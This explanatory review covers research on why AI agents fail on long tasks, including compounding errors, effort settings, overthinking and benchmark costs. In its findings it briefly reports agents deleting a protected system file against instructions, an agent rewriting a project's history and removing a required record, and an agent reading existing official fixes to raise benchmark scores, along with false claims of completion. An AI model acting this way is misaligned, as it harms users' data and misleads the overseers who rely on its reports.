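chance of success = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

Here *λ* sets the time scale. When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. An agent that survived the first hour of a task therefore seemed less likely to fail in the second.

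The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a two-hour half-life, the 99% horizon is about 1 minute 45 seconds if *k* is 1, and about 6 seconds if *k* is 0.6. The data can't settle which curve is right. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord points out that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

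### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The failure rate may only appear to fall because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 81% of the easy two-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall, where the half-life model would predict 25%. The agent's failure rate on any given task stays constant, but it appears more reliable in the second hour because it failed most of the hard tasks in the first.

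Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proved that measuring the curve more precisely can't solve the problem, because any curve of either kind in use could also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises from start to finish.

METR's repeated runs show that an agent's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin flip, all six runs (METR's usual number) would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% success rate therefore mostly reflects how many tasks of that length the agent can do, and much less how its results vary from run to run.

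Zhao used repeated runs to get around the mixing problem. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that a single run completes a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example above, both are 41%. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. Failure rates seemed to rise for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, but this evidence is weak, because the rise wasn't clear for any of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

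All of these readings also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Researchers generally can't test this assumption using only scores recorded at the end of a task, so they have to check the steps along the way.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues built a simple task in which a model could fail only at execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't have to plan because the experimenters choose the words.

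They first told the models to answer without any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have reached the sixty-ninth. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, even though the later additions were no harder than the first. (The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake didn't count again.)

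The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length accounted for some of the decline. This effect shrank as models got larger, and the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. But every model did worse as the share of errors in its history rose, and larger size did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because models learn in training to produce likely continuations of text, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

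Reasoning removed the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models that think before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking non-reasoning models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting old turns helped.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up more than six numbers at once without reasoning. When models could reason, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900.

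Later work suggests that reasoning weakens self-conditioning but doesn't always remove it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with failed attempts at the problem included in the prompt. Their new solutions stayed close to the failed ones and often repeated similar errors, even when the models were told that the earlier attempt was wrong. The effect was weaker in frontier models than in small open ones, but it was still present. When gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, repeatedly revised its own answers, they got worse.

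The two findings are compatible. In the adding task, the setup removed the reasoning models' earlier reasoning, so they saw only their old totals, and each turn required just one small addition. In *Contextual Drag*, the models saw the whole failed argument and the problems were hard. A coding agent that has spent an hour on a bad approach is closer to the *Contextual Drag* case, since its failed code and commands are still in the conversation. The experiments date from February 2026 or earlier, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in the newest models.

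### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested whether the early steps of a task get harder when the task is longer. Each task was a chain of calculations, and at each step the model multiplied the previous value by one number from a list and added another. A 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as its shorter version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length.

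The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. Three more comparisons on the same model showed drops of about 10 to 14 percentage points. Zhao also found that gpt-oss-20b's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in 96-step chains than in 48-step chains.

Most of the drop in Qwen3-8B's success came from the longer lists in the prompt. Zhao gave the model lists for 48 steps but asked for only the first 24 values, and found that list length alone lowered its score by 11.5 points. The extra input was 144 tokens, a tiny fraction of what the model can read. On gpt-oss-20b, list length explained about half of the drop.

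The second half of a chain was much harder than the first. If both halves had been equally reliable, the chance of completing 48 steps would have been the square of the chance of completing 24. Qwen3-8B's success rate was about 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that. But when Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's error rate fell to about that of a short task. This suggests that dividing a long task into shorter ones can restore accuracy, provided that something checks each result before the next task starts.

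The experiment tested two small open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the numbers don't carry over to agents that write software. It does show that the steps of a task can't be treated as independent draws with a fixed error rate, even when the steps are nearly identical.

### Finding and repairing errors

An agent that runs its own code usually notices a mistake when the program crashes. If it finds and repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance in the formula that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that is 99% accurate and repairs nine errors in ten can manage about 693 steps instead of 69, the same as an agent that is 99.9% accurate and repairs none. Using tokens to run tests can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent completes as much as a better model would.

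People may be better than agents at correcting earlier failures. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that this ability may explain the difference, but the curve also pools people of different ability, and that alone would flatten it.

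Agents do recover when they can see a score, unlike in the *p*^*n* model, where a run that has gone wrong never catches up. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied runs on two benchmarks, AutoLab (research engineering) and FrontierSWE (software), in which agents submit work repeatedly and a verifier grades it. They compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in the run. Over the next tenth of the time budget, a run that was 10 points behind the others gained 2.4 points more than they did on AutoLab and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. The comparison covers only runs that kept working.

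Agents do much worse when they have to find errors themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-review is especially bad at finding. If this is right, better models alone won't solve the problem.

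Errors are harder to locate in longer runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models review the records of agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' ability to find the first error fell more than their ability to judge individual steps. An agent that can't tell where it went wrong is likely to fix a symptom rather than the cause.

How an agent chooses its actions also affects whether it recovers from errors. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared methods in simple environments with no randomness. Agents that reasoned about one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error. Agents that looked ahead and evaluated whole sequences of actions recovered no matter where the first error occurred. Looking ahead is easier in these environments than in a real software project, where the agent often can't predict what a change will do.

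### Where long tasks go wrong

An uncorrected error often spoils work that is otherwise sound. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gave models long data analyses in which later questions depend on earlier results. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. In the most common kind, the model handled a turn correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. Failures to recall earlier information were less frequent. Errors can therefore be correlated. A single bad filter early in an analysis can make twenty later answers wrong, and counting them as twenty independent errors would badly understate the model's accuracy per step.

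Steps also differ in difficulty, and the hardest ones may be decisions whose effects appear much later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on such decisions in long tasks and found that accuracy fell as the delay before the consequences grew. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models thought longest about the hardest decisions, so they seem to have recognised that these were hard. They probably couldn't choose well because the evidence they needed only appears once the later work has begun.

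The time a task takes a person is therefore a rough guide to how many chances an agent has to fail. An agent with a one-hour half-life should complete 98% of two-minute tasks and 71% of half-hour tasks. But Fithian found that tasks across that range are about equally difficult for AI.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held up or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. Under the *p*^*n* model, the largest losses come at the beginning, so this pattern suggests that each added subtask reduced success more than the last. Some of the sharpness may come from measuring length in subtasks, since one subtask can add several actions. The drop came at very different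 points, after a few additions for web tasks but later for database and operating-system tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model sort the failures into seven types. About 72% came from problems in carrying out the task, such as bad plans, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated mistakes. The rest came from false assumptions and lost or ignored information. The categories overlap, and on a sample of 40 failed runs, two human experts agreed only moderately (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the model agreed closely with one human (0.84).

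The study concludes that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix the main causes of failure, but its evidence is thin. The curves come from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, and time horizons have grown many times over since. Better planning and memory may well help, but the study doesn't show that stronger models would keep failing in the same way.

### Lost and ignored information

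Agents sometimes fail because they have lost information they need. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was scrolling through a list of contributors to a software project and lost the earlier figures when the history outgrew its context window. Another agent lost notices about who owned which files. In a long Minecraft game, a summary of earlier steps left out navigation decisions that the agent still needed. However, tests by Salle and colleagues suggest that compaction isn't the main reason scores fall on long tasks, at least for models with large context windows.

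Agents also ignore instructions that are still in their context. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the user told an agent not to modify sensitive system files, and the agent later wrote and ran a script that deleted one. A larger context window wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent still had the instruction. Important restrictions are therefore safer as permissions that the system enforces than as text in the prompt.

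Writing down the current value at every step helps models keep track of information that changes during a run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a simple counter this way, reading it back and adding one each time, and the count stayed accurate over long runs. In an experiment by Pai and Xian with 196 dependent tool calls, models had to track the round number without writing it down, and they made mistakes in the count. But even the written counter became unreliable when the 2026 experiment inserted blocks of extra text into the conversation. The models then lost count far more often than they mishandled the current item.

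## Does more thinking at each step help or hurt a long run?

More thinking before each action could prevent some of the errors that ruin long tasks. An agent can use the extra thinking to plan ahead, compare ways of fixing a bug, or check a test result before relying on it. Under the *p*^*n* model, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete.

The compute used by extra thinking also grows with the length of the run. If the harness keeps the thinking in the conversation, the model processes it again on every later turn. The context window also fills faster, so compaction happens sooner.

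Much of this thinking may be dispensable once the agent has acted. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark text in agents' records that repeated known information or added nothing. Deleting the marked text during runs removed 41–46% of the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and largely preserved its results on software repairs and tool-use tasks. But the software deleted the text only after Kimi K3 had written it, so the model may have needed some of that text to choose its next action. Early thinking seems to matter more. When the researchers deleted marked text from only the first turn of the tool-use tasks, success fell from 75.3% to 65.6%.

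### Overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps. Usually it just wastes tokens, but sometimes the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used budget forcing to make two open models think for 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 competition mathematics problems. The better model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, scored 28.2% at 500 tokens, 53.8% at 8,000, 55.8% at 12,000 and 54.9% at 16,000. The first increases added about 3 points per 500 tokens, and the last added nothing. The final drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem, which is weak evidence of harm.

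The paper also reports that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. From 8,000 tokens on, it reports 43 changes to a right answer and 61 to a wrong one, yet accuracy is higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000, so the counts can't be correct as described. The individual cases are more convincing. The researchers read 80 of the changes to a wrong answer, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right one. In one case, the model had correctly counted 220 arrangements, then decided it had overcounted and answered 198.

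In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured more carefully how often this happens. Every 512 tokens, they checked what answer a small reasoning model would give, without affecting its original reasoning. This gave them 379 points at which the model had a correct answer, and they let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer all four times at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Stopping every attempt at its best moment, which requires knowing the right answer, would have raised the model's overall accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points and saved 39% of the tokens.

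Their paper also explains why overthinking can look worse than it is. Many curves show accuracy only among the attempts still running at each length. Easy problems finish early, so the remaining ones are harder. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the small model's accuracy on this measure fell by 8.3 points. The attempts still running improved by 8.5 points, but removing the finished attempts from the average lowered it by 16.8. The researchers found that continuing attempts improved in all six models they tested. These were small models solving mathematics problems, so the exact rates may not apply to large agents.

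### Inverse scaling

On some tasks, more thinking reliably makes a model less accurate, a pattern called inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote simple questions that produce this effect. In one type, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, include as many as five irrelevant statements about things such as probabilities, and ask how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

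DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer when it chose how much to think, but not when the researchers told it how much to think. A response may be long because the model is already confused, so a drop under an assigned budget is better evidence that the thinking itself does harm. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both kinds of experiment.

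Gema and colleagues found that the models kept trying to use every piece of information in the prompt. This could affect agents too, because they accumulate plenty of irrelevant material over a long run, such as old logs and abandoned code. But the researchers tested 2025 models on questions designed to mislead them, and the same models showed no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

### What higher effort changes in agents

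Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied the effort setting for eight models on four benchmarks and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On TerminalBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed.

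The agents attempted each task once per setting, so chance could easily explain this result. In thirteen coin tosses, a split of eight to five or wider happens more than half the time. When the researchers repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The result suggests that extra effort had stopped helping, but not that it did harm. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

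The effect on cost is much clearer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, going from low to extra-high effort raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 and the number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4. Effort therefore affects the number of steps as well as the thinking at each one. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money. GPT-5.6 Luna made about four times as many calls with no reasoning as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

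Agents used some of the extra steps to check their work. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at higher effort, including on tasks they failed at both settings. More checks don't help if they miss the important problems. GLM-5.2 passed a code repository cleanup task at lower effort. At maximum effort it checked more, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed a record it was supposed to keep.

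Agents also used extra steps to look for existing answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include the project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its extra-high score dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. A benchmark score can therefore rise with effort partly because the agent finds the existing fix more often.

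### Published effort curves

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes GPT-6 Astra's scores at every effort setting on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks. The research benchmarks *CaveBench* (2026) and *Reveree* (2026) also compared effort settings, the first on physical reasoning from images and the second on agents' ability to work out how compiled programs function.

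| Model and test | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Intelligence Index | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5, FrontierCode Diamond | 11.5% | – | – | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| OpenAI's Sol, CaveBench | 59.5% | – | 74.0% | – | – |
| Google's Gemini, CaveBench | 15.5% | – | 8.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus, Reveree | 51.7% | – | 48.3% | 44.8% | – |

GPT-6 Astra gains 12 points from low to high effort but only 2 more from high to max. Fable 5's score on FrontierCode Diamond nearly triples from low to max, but almost all of that gain comes by extra-high. GPT-5.5 scores about 5–6% on the same tasks at every setting, which suggests that more thinking does little for a model that lacks the necessary ability.

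Some of these declines are stronger evidence than others. Opus's scores on Reveree correspond to 15, 14 and 13 solved challenges out of 29, so each drop may be a single challenge. Gemini's fall on CaveBench, from 31 correct answers out of 200 to 16, is less likely to be chance. *CaveBench* suggests that more thinking may make a model attend to more details of an image without helping it interpret them correctly.

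Maximum effort isn't always best for long runs. Vending-Bench tests whether a model can run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally reported that the model did best on this test at max effort, but Anthropic corrected this to high effort two days later.

Anthropic's current developer guide, *Effort*, recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which already gives most of the gain. It recommends extra-high only for the hardest long tasks where the developer has measured a benefit, and says that max often adds only a little. Very low effort is also risky in long runs. With a long agent prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early.

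### Choosing between several actions

An agent can also use more compute at a step by generating several candidate actions and choosing one. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested this with agents that operate websites. At every step, the agent generated a fixed number of candidate actions and took the most common one.

On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one candidate to 43.2% with ten. Twenty candidates gave 43.0% and used about 19 times as many tokens as one. On Online-Mind2Web, where tasks take more steps, success fell steadily from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues think that candidates often described the same action in different words, which split the vote.

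Asking the model to compare the candidates and pick one worked better. With five candidates, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. But the extra model call (the "arbiter") sometimes rejected a correct action that appeared in nearly all the candidates.

Their method, CATTS, therefore calls the arbiter only when the candidates disagree enough. One measure of disagreement is the margin between the two most popular actions. If nine of ten candidates propose the same click and one proposes another, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they split 4–3–3, it is only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would act immediately in the first case and call the arbiter in the second. The alternative measure is entropy:

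*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

where *p*(*a*) is the share of candidates that propose action *a*. Entropy is zero when they all agree and rises as they spread across more actions. Failed runs had higher entropy than successful ones, especially in later steps.

CATTS beat majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than giving every step the same extra compute. Majority voting is a weak baseline on Online-Mind2Web, where it did worse than a single candidate. Still, varying the compute by step makes sense for long runs, because many steps are routine and a few decisions matter a lot.

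### More history and more turns

Longer thinking and extra turns both fill an agent's context. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) gave small open models different amounts of history and different step limits on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Without any past screenshots, the agents completed about 18% of tasks on average and often repeated the same clicks. Success rose to more than 25% with one past screenshot and 28.6% with four, then fell to 27.2% with eight.

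Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 made little difference to success for most of the models. Fewer runs hit the limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly treating the task as complete. The extra steps didn't help much because these models mostly couldn't recover from mistakes.

A Carnegie Mellon University study, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), found that larger agents can also get worse as turns accumulate. The researchers tested models from 2025 on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They started a new run for each context budget and used the harness to prompt the agent to keep thinking whenever it tried to finish, until it had filled the budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. In some cases it fluctuated or fell from the start.

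Li and colleagues also define a plateau statistically. They count an increase in the budget as a real improvement if the average gain per task exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The plateau is the budget reached by the last such increase, which was 112,000 tokens for Qwen3-235B on search tasks. The next increase failed the test, but that only means its benefit was unclear. With more tasks, the same method could put the plateau at a higher budget.

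The fall in accuracy has at least two possible causes. Agents sometimes lost a correct answer as their history grew, but each new run could also take a different path by chance. Summaries and feedback from GPT-5 raised scores, yet the curves still levelled off or fell. The study didn't test methods that shrink the context, such as compaction, so its results may not apply to harnesses that use them.

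Allowing an agent to take more turns is also different from forcing it to, because it can still stop when it has finished. Li and colleagues' agents had to continue even if they already had the right answer. *SWE-Master* (2026) instead raised the limit for coding agents from 25 turns to 150 and found large gains, with a plateau beyond about 125.

### When maximum effort pays

Maximum effort helps most on tasks that are hard for a model but not beyond it. On easy tasks, the extra effort doesn't improve the result. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two software tasks at all five effort settings, and on one of them the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. In Zhou, Ling and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest mathematics problems and 7,500 on the hardest.

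Models are poor at judging in advance how much effort a task needs. When Sun and colleagues let models choose an effort level from the task description, their choices were not consistently better than random ones. An agent's failures are more informative. Anthropic recommends higher effort when Claude skipped a file, didn't run the tests or gave up partway, and a more capable model when Claude had the information, clearly tried and still failed.

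With a reliable verifier, an agent can start at low effort and use the highest setting only after a failure. On TerminalBench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with always using the highest setting, and cost 17.4% less. The comparison favors this strategy because only it allows a second attempt. Sun and colleagues found that the strategy matched or improved success for every model on every benchmark, but four of the eight models cost more this way on TerminalBench.

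Extra thinking is also safer when the harness keeps earlier answers. In AISI's tests without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues normally gave a run credit for its best answer. When they scored only the first or last answer, success fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Some of that drop may come from noise in the grading model, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Success did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

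A harness can save every version of the work and return the one that scores best on a verifier. When there is no verifier, a language model can choose the version instead, and a small AISI pilot suggests that it can do this well enough to recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

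## Does extra effort finish the last stages of a task?

An agent has finished a task only when its work meets every requirement, so MirrorCode didn't count the near-perfect rebuilds of gotree as solutions. Extra compute can therefore raise an agent's average score without producing many more finished tasks.

### Why the end differs from the middle

Suppose a task has 20 independent requirements, and an agent meets each one with probability 0.95. The chance that it meets all of them is

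0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

On average the agent meets 19 of the 20 requirements, but it finishes the task only 36% of the time. It misses exactly one requirement slightly more often, 38% of the time. Halving the failure rate per requirement raises the average score by just 2.5 percentage points but the chance of finishing to 60%. For a 90% chance, the agent would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

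The *p*^*n* formula applies here too, but to requirements for the finished work rather than steps towards it. An agent can return to a missed requirement at any time before it submits, so extra effort ought to help. The formula also assumes that requirements fail independently, but they often fail together because one bad component can break several features. An agent with the same average score then finishes more often. If all 20 requirements always passed or failed together, an agent with an average score of 95% would finish 95% of the time.

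Finding and fixing earlier mistakes gets harder late in a task. Midway through, a crash or a failing test shows the agent what to work on next. Once the visible tests pass, the remaining defects produce no error message, and the agent has to guess where to look. Suppose each round of checking finds and repairs half of the remaining defects. In the example above, one round would raise the chance of finishing from 36% to 60%, a second to 78% and a third to 88%. More rounds won't remove a defect that the agent's checks can't detect.

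Late repairs can also break things that already worked. If each repair has a probability *b* of breaking another requirement, removing one defect takes 1/(1 − *b*) repairs on average. That is about 1.1 repairs when *b* is 0.1, but 5 when *b* is 0.8, as it might be in badly tangled code. This assumes the agent notices each new break. An agent that doesn't rerun its old tests may miss some and leave the work worse than it was.

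### Partial scores on long tasks

A pass-or-fail grade can't distinguish a run that missed one requirement from a run that achieved nothing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, therefore gave partial credit on 46 long tasks, which include reproducing research results, repairing scientific software, playing long games and working through legal and financial cases. Agents work in a command line for up to 90 minutes. Each task is a set of subtasks, and when the run ends a program scores every subtask from 0 to 1. The score for the whole task is a weighted average:

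*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where *r*ₖ is the score on subtask *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. The weights are equal by default, though some tasks put more on the final goal. An agent that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.6 on four equal subtasks gets 0.9.

Many of the tasks start from a deliberately broken project. The agent can run public checks, but these cover only file formats and a few simple examples, and they add little to the score. Most of the score comes from hidden cases with complications such as renamed fields, missing values, added noise or rotated images, so an agent can pass every public check and still be far from finished.

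A run passes if it scores at least 0.95. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, tested 15 models, and an update raised the number to 17.

| Score | First version (690 runs) | Update (782 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more (pass) | 30 | 50 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 (near-miss) | 73 | 90 |
| 0.05 to 0.75 | 360 | 401 |
| Below 0.05 | 227 | 241 |

Near-misses outnumber passes in both versions. Li and colleagues describe near-misses as runs that got very close but failed the last few steps or checks. This description fits some near-misses better than others, because a score of 0.75 can mean that an agent did everything slightly inaccurately or that it left a quarter of the work undone.

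A run passes with a score of 0.95, so a pass doesn't guarantee that the work is complete either. When the first version required a perfect score, the average pass rate fell from 4.3% to 1.7%, which means only about 12 of the 30 passing runs had met every requirement. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed seven tasks at the 0.95 threshold and five with a perfect score.

If the earlier results stayed the same, the two added models passed 20 of their 92 runs, about five times the rate of the first 15 models. This suggests that pass rates can differ greatly between models, even when each has the same 90 minutes.

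### How the failed runs ended

The update breaks down how 660 unresolved runs ended, although 732 of its 782 runs scored below 0.95. The first version's 690 runs minus its 30 passes also gives 660, so the breakdown seems to leave out the two added models.

Of those 660 runs, 518 ran out of time, 124 were ended by the agent, and 18 failed because of harness errors. The runs that timed out had low average scores, between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Most of these agents were far from finishing, and a few more minutes wouldn't have been enough. A timeout also doesn't show whether an agent needed two hours or would never have succeeded.

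The near-misses are more promising. In the first version, the agent itself ended only 14 of the 73 near-miss runs. Even if all 18 harness errors happened in near-misses, at least 41 of these agents were still working when the 90 minutes ran out. Those agents are the most likely to have finished with more time.

The other 14 were false finishes, in which the agent stopped with time to spare after doing most of the task. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped with a score of 0.92 on a task about speeding up a database. Half of the false finishes came from a single legal task, on which seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Because their scores were so similar, the cause is more likely to be something about the task than poor judgment by each model. They may all have made mistakes that nothing in the task could reveal, or the instructions or grading may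 have been flawed.

False finishes made up only 2% of runs, so they account for few of the failures on this benchmark. They would probably account for more with a longer time limit, because more runs would get far enough to end in one.

### Three hours instead of ninety minutes

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026), by largely the same team, doubles the time limit to three hours. A verifier scores the work every 30 minutes. The benchmark now has 77 tasks. In 30 of the new ones, the agent must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of an existing scientific or engineering tool. The agent gets six examples of that behaviour, and the verifier tests the program on three hidden ones.

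GPT-6 Astra passed 37 of the 77 tasks (48%), 33 of them with a perfect score. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32, and Kimi K3 passed 17. Across all 15 models, 192 of 1,145 runs passed.

The best pass rate was about three times GPT-5.5's 15% on the first version, but much of that rise came from the new tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 24 of the 30 reconstruction tasks and only 13 of the other 47, nearly all of which come from the original benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on those 47, passing 14 (30%), so the best pass rate on roughly the same tasks doubled. The longer limit can't explain all of that increase either, because the models were newer, the team had fixed faults in the tasks, and the harness checked each claim of completion and sent the agent back to work if the claim was wrong.

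The 30-minute scores better show what the additional time was worth. Of the tasks that models solved, 42% took more than an hour and 21% took more than two. These figures overstate the value of persistence because some models are slow. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 typically took two hours to solve a task, but it needed only 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68. Each step took 141 seconds, compared with 23 for the fastest model.

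The strongest models gained little from the last two hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 tasks by the measure used for these checkpoints, 34 of them within the first hour. On the 47 tasks outside the reconstruction set, its average score rose from 0.53 after one hour to 0.56 after three, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

Late effort improved many more runs than it finished. In one set of 693 runs, 181 raised their score by more than 0.05 after the first hour, but only 38 went on to pass. Fewer runs got worse. Li and colleagues found 65 that ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly on games or puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position.

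On some tasks, agents never reached the last stage, even with the extra 90 minutes. On 24 of the 77 tasks, no model passed, and on nine of those none scored above 0.2, a score that leaves much more to do than a final check. Eight of the nine required the agent to find and repair faults in an analysis.

### What a finished task costs

Spending and completion often don't go together. The table shows the six models that passed the most tasks in version 2.0.

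| Model | Tasks passed (of 77) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $397 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $68 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $32 |
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 | $37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 | $19 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cost ten times as much as Hunyuan hy4 and passed the same number of tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed five more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the full set cost about $30,600 instead of $5,200, or about $5,000 for each additional task passed. These are list prices without caching discounts, so the real bills could be much lower. In the earlier version, GPT-5.4 cost more per task than GPT-5.5 ($28 versus $21) but passed only one task, compared with seven for GPT-5.5.

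Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra used an average of $664 on an unsolved task and $101 on a solved one. Some of that gap exists because a solved run can end early, while an unsolved one usually continues until time runs out.

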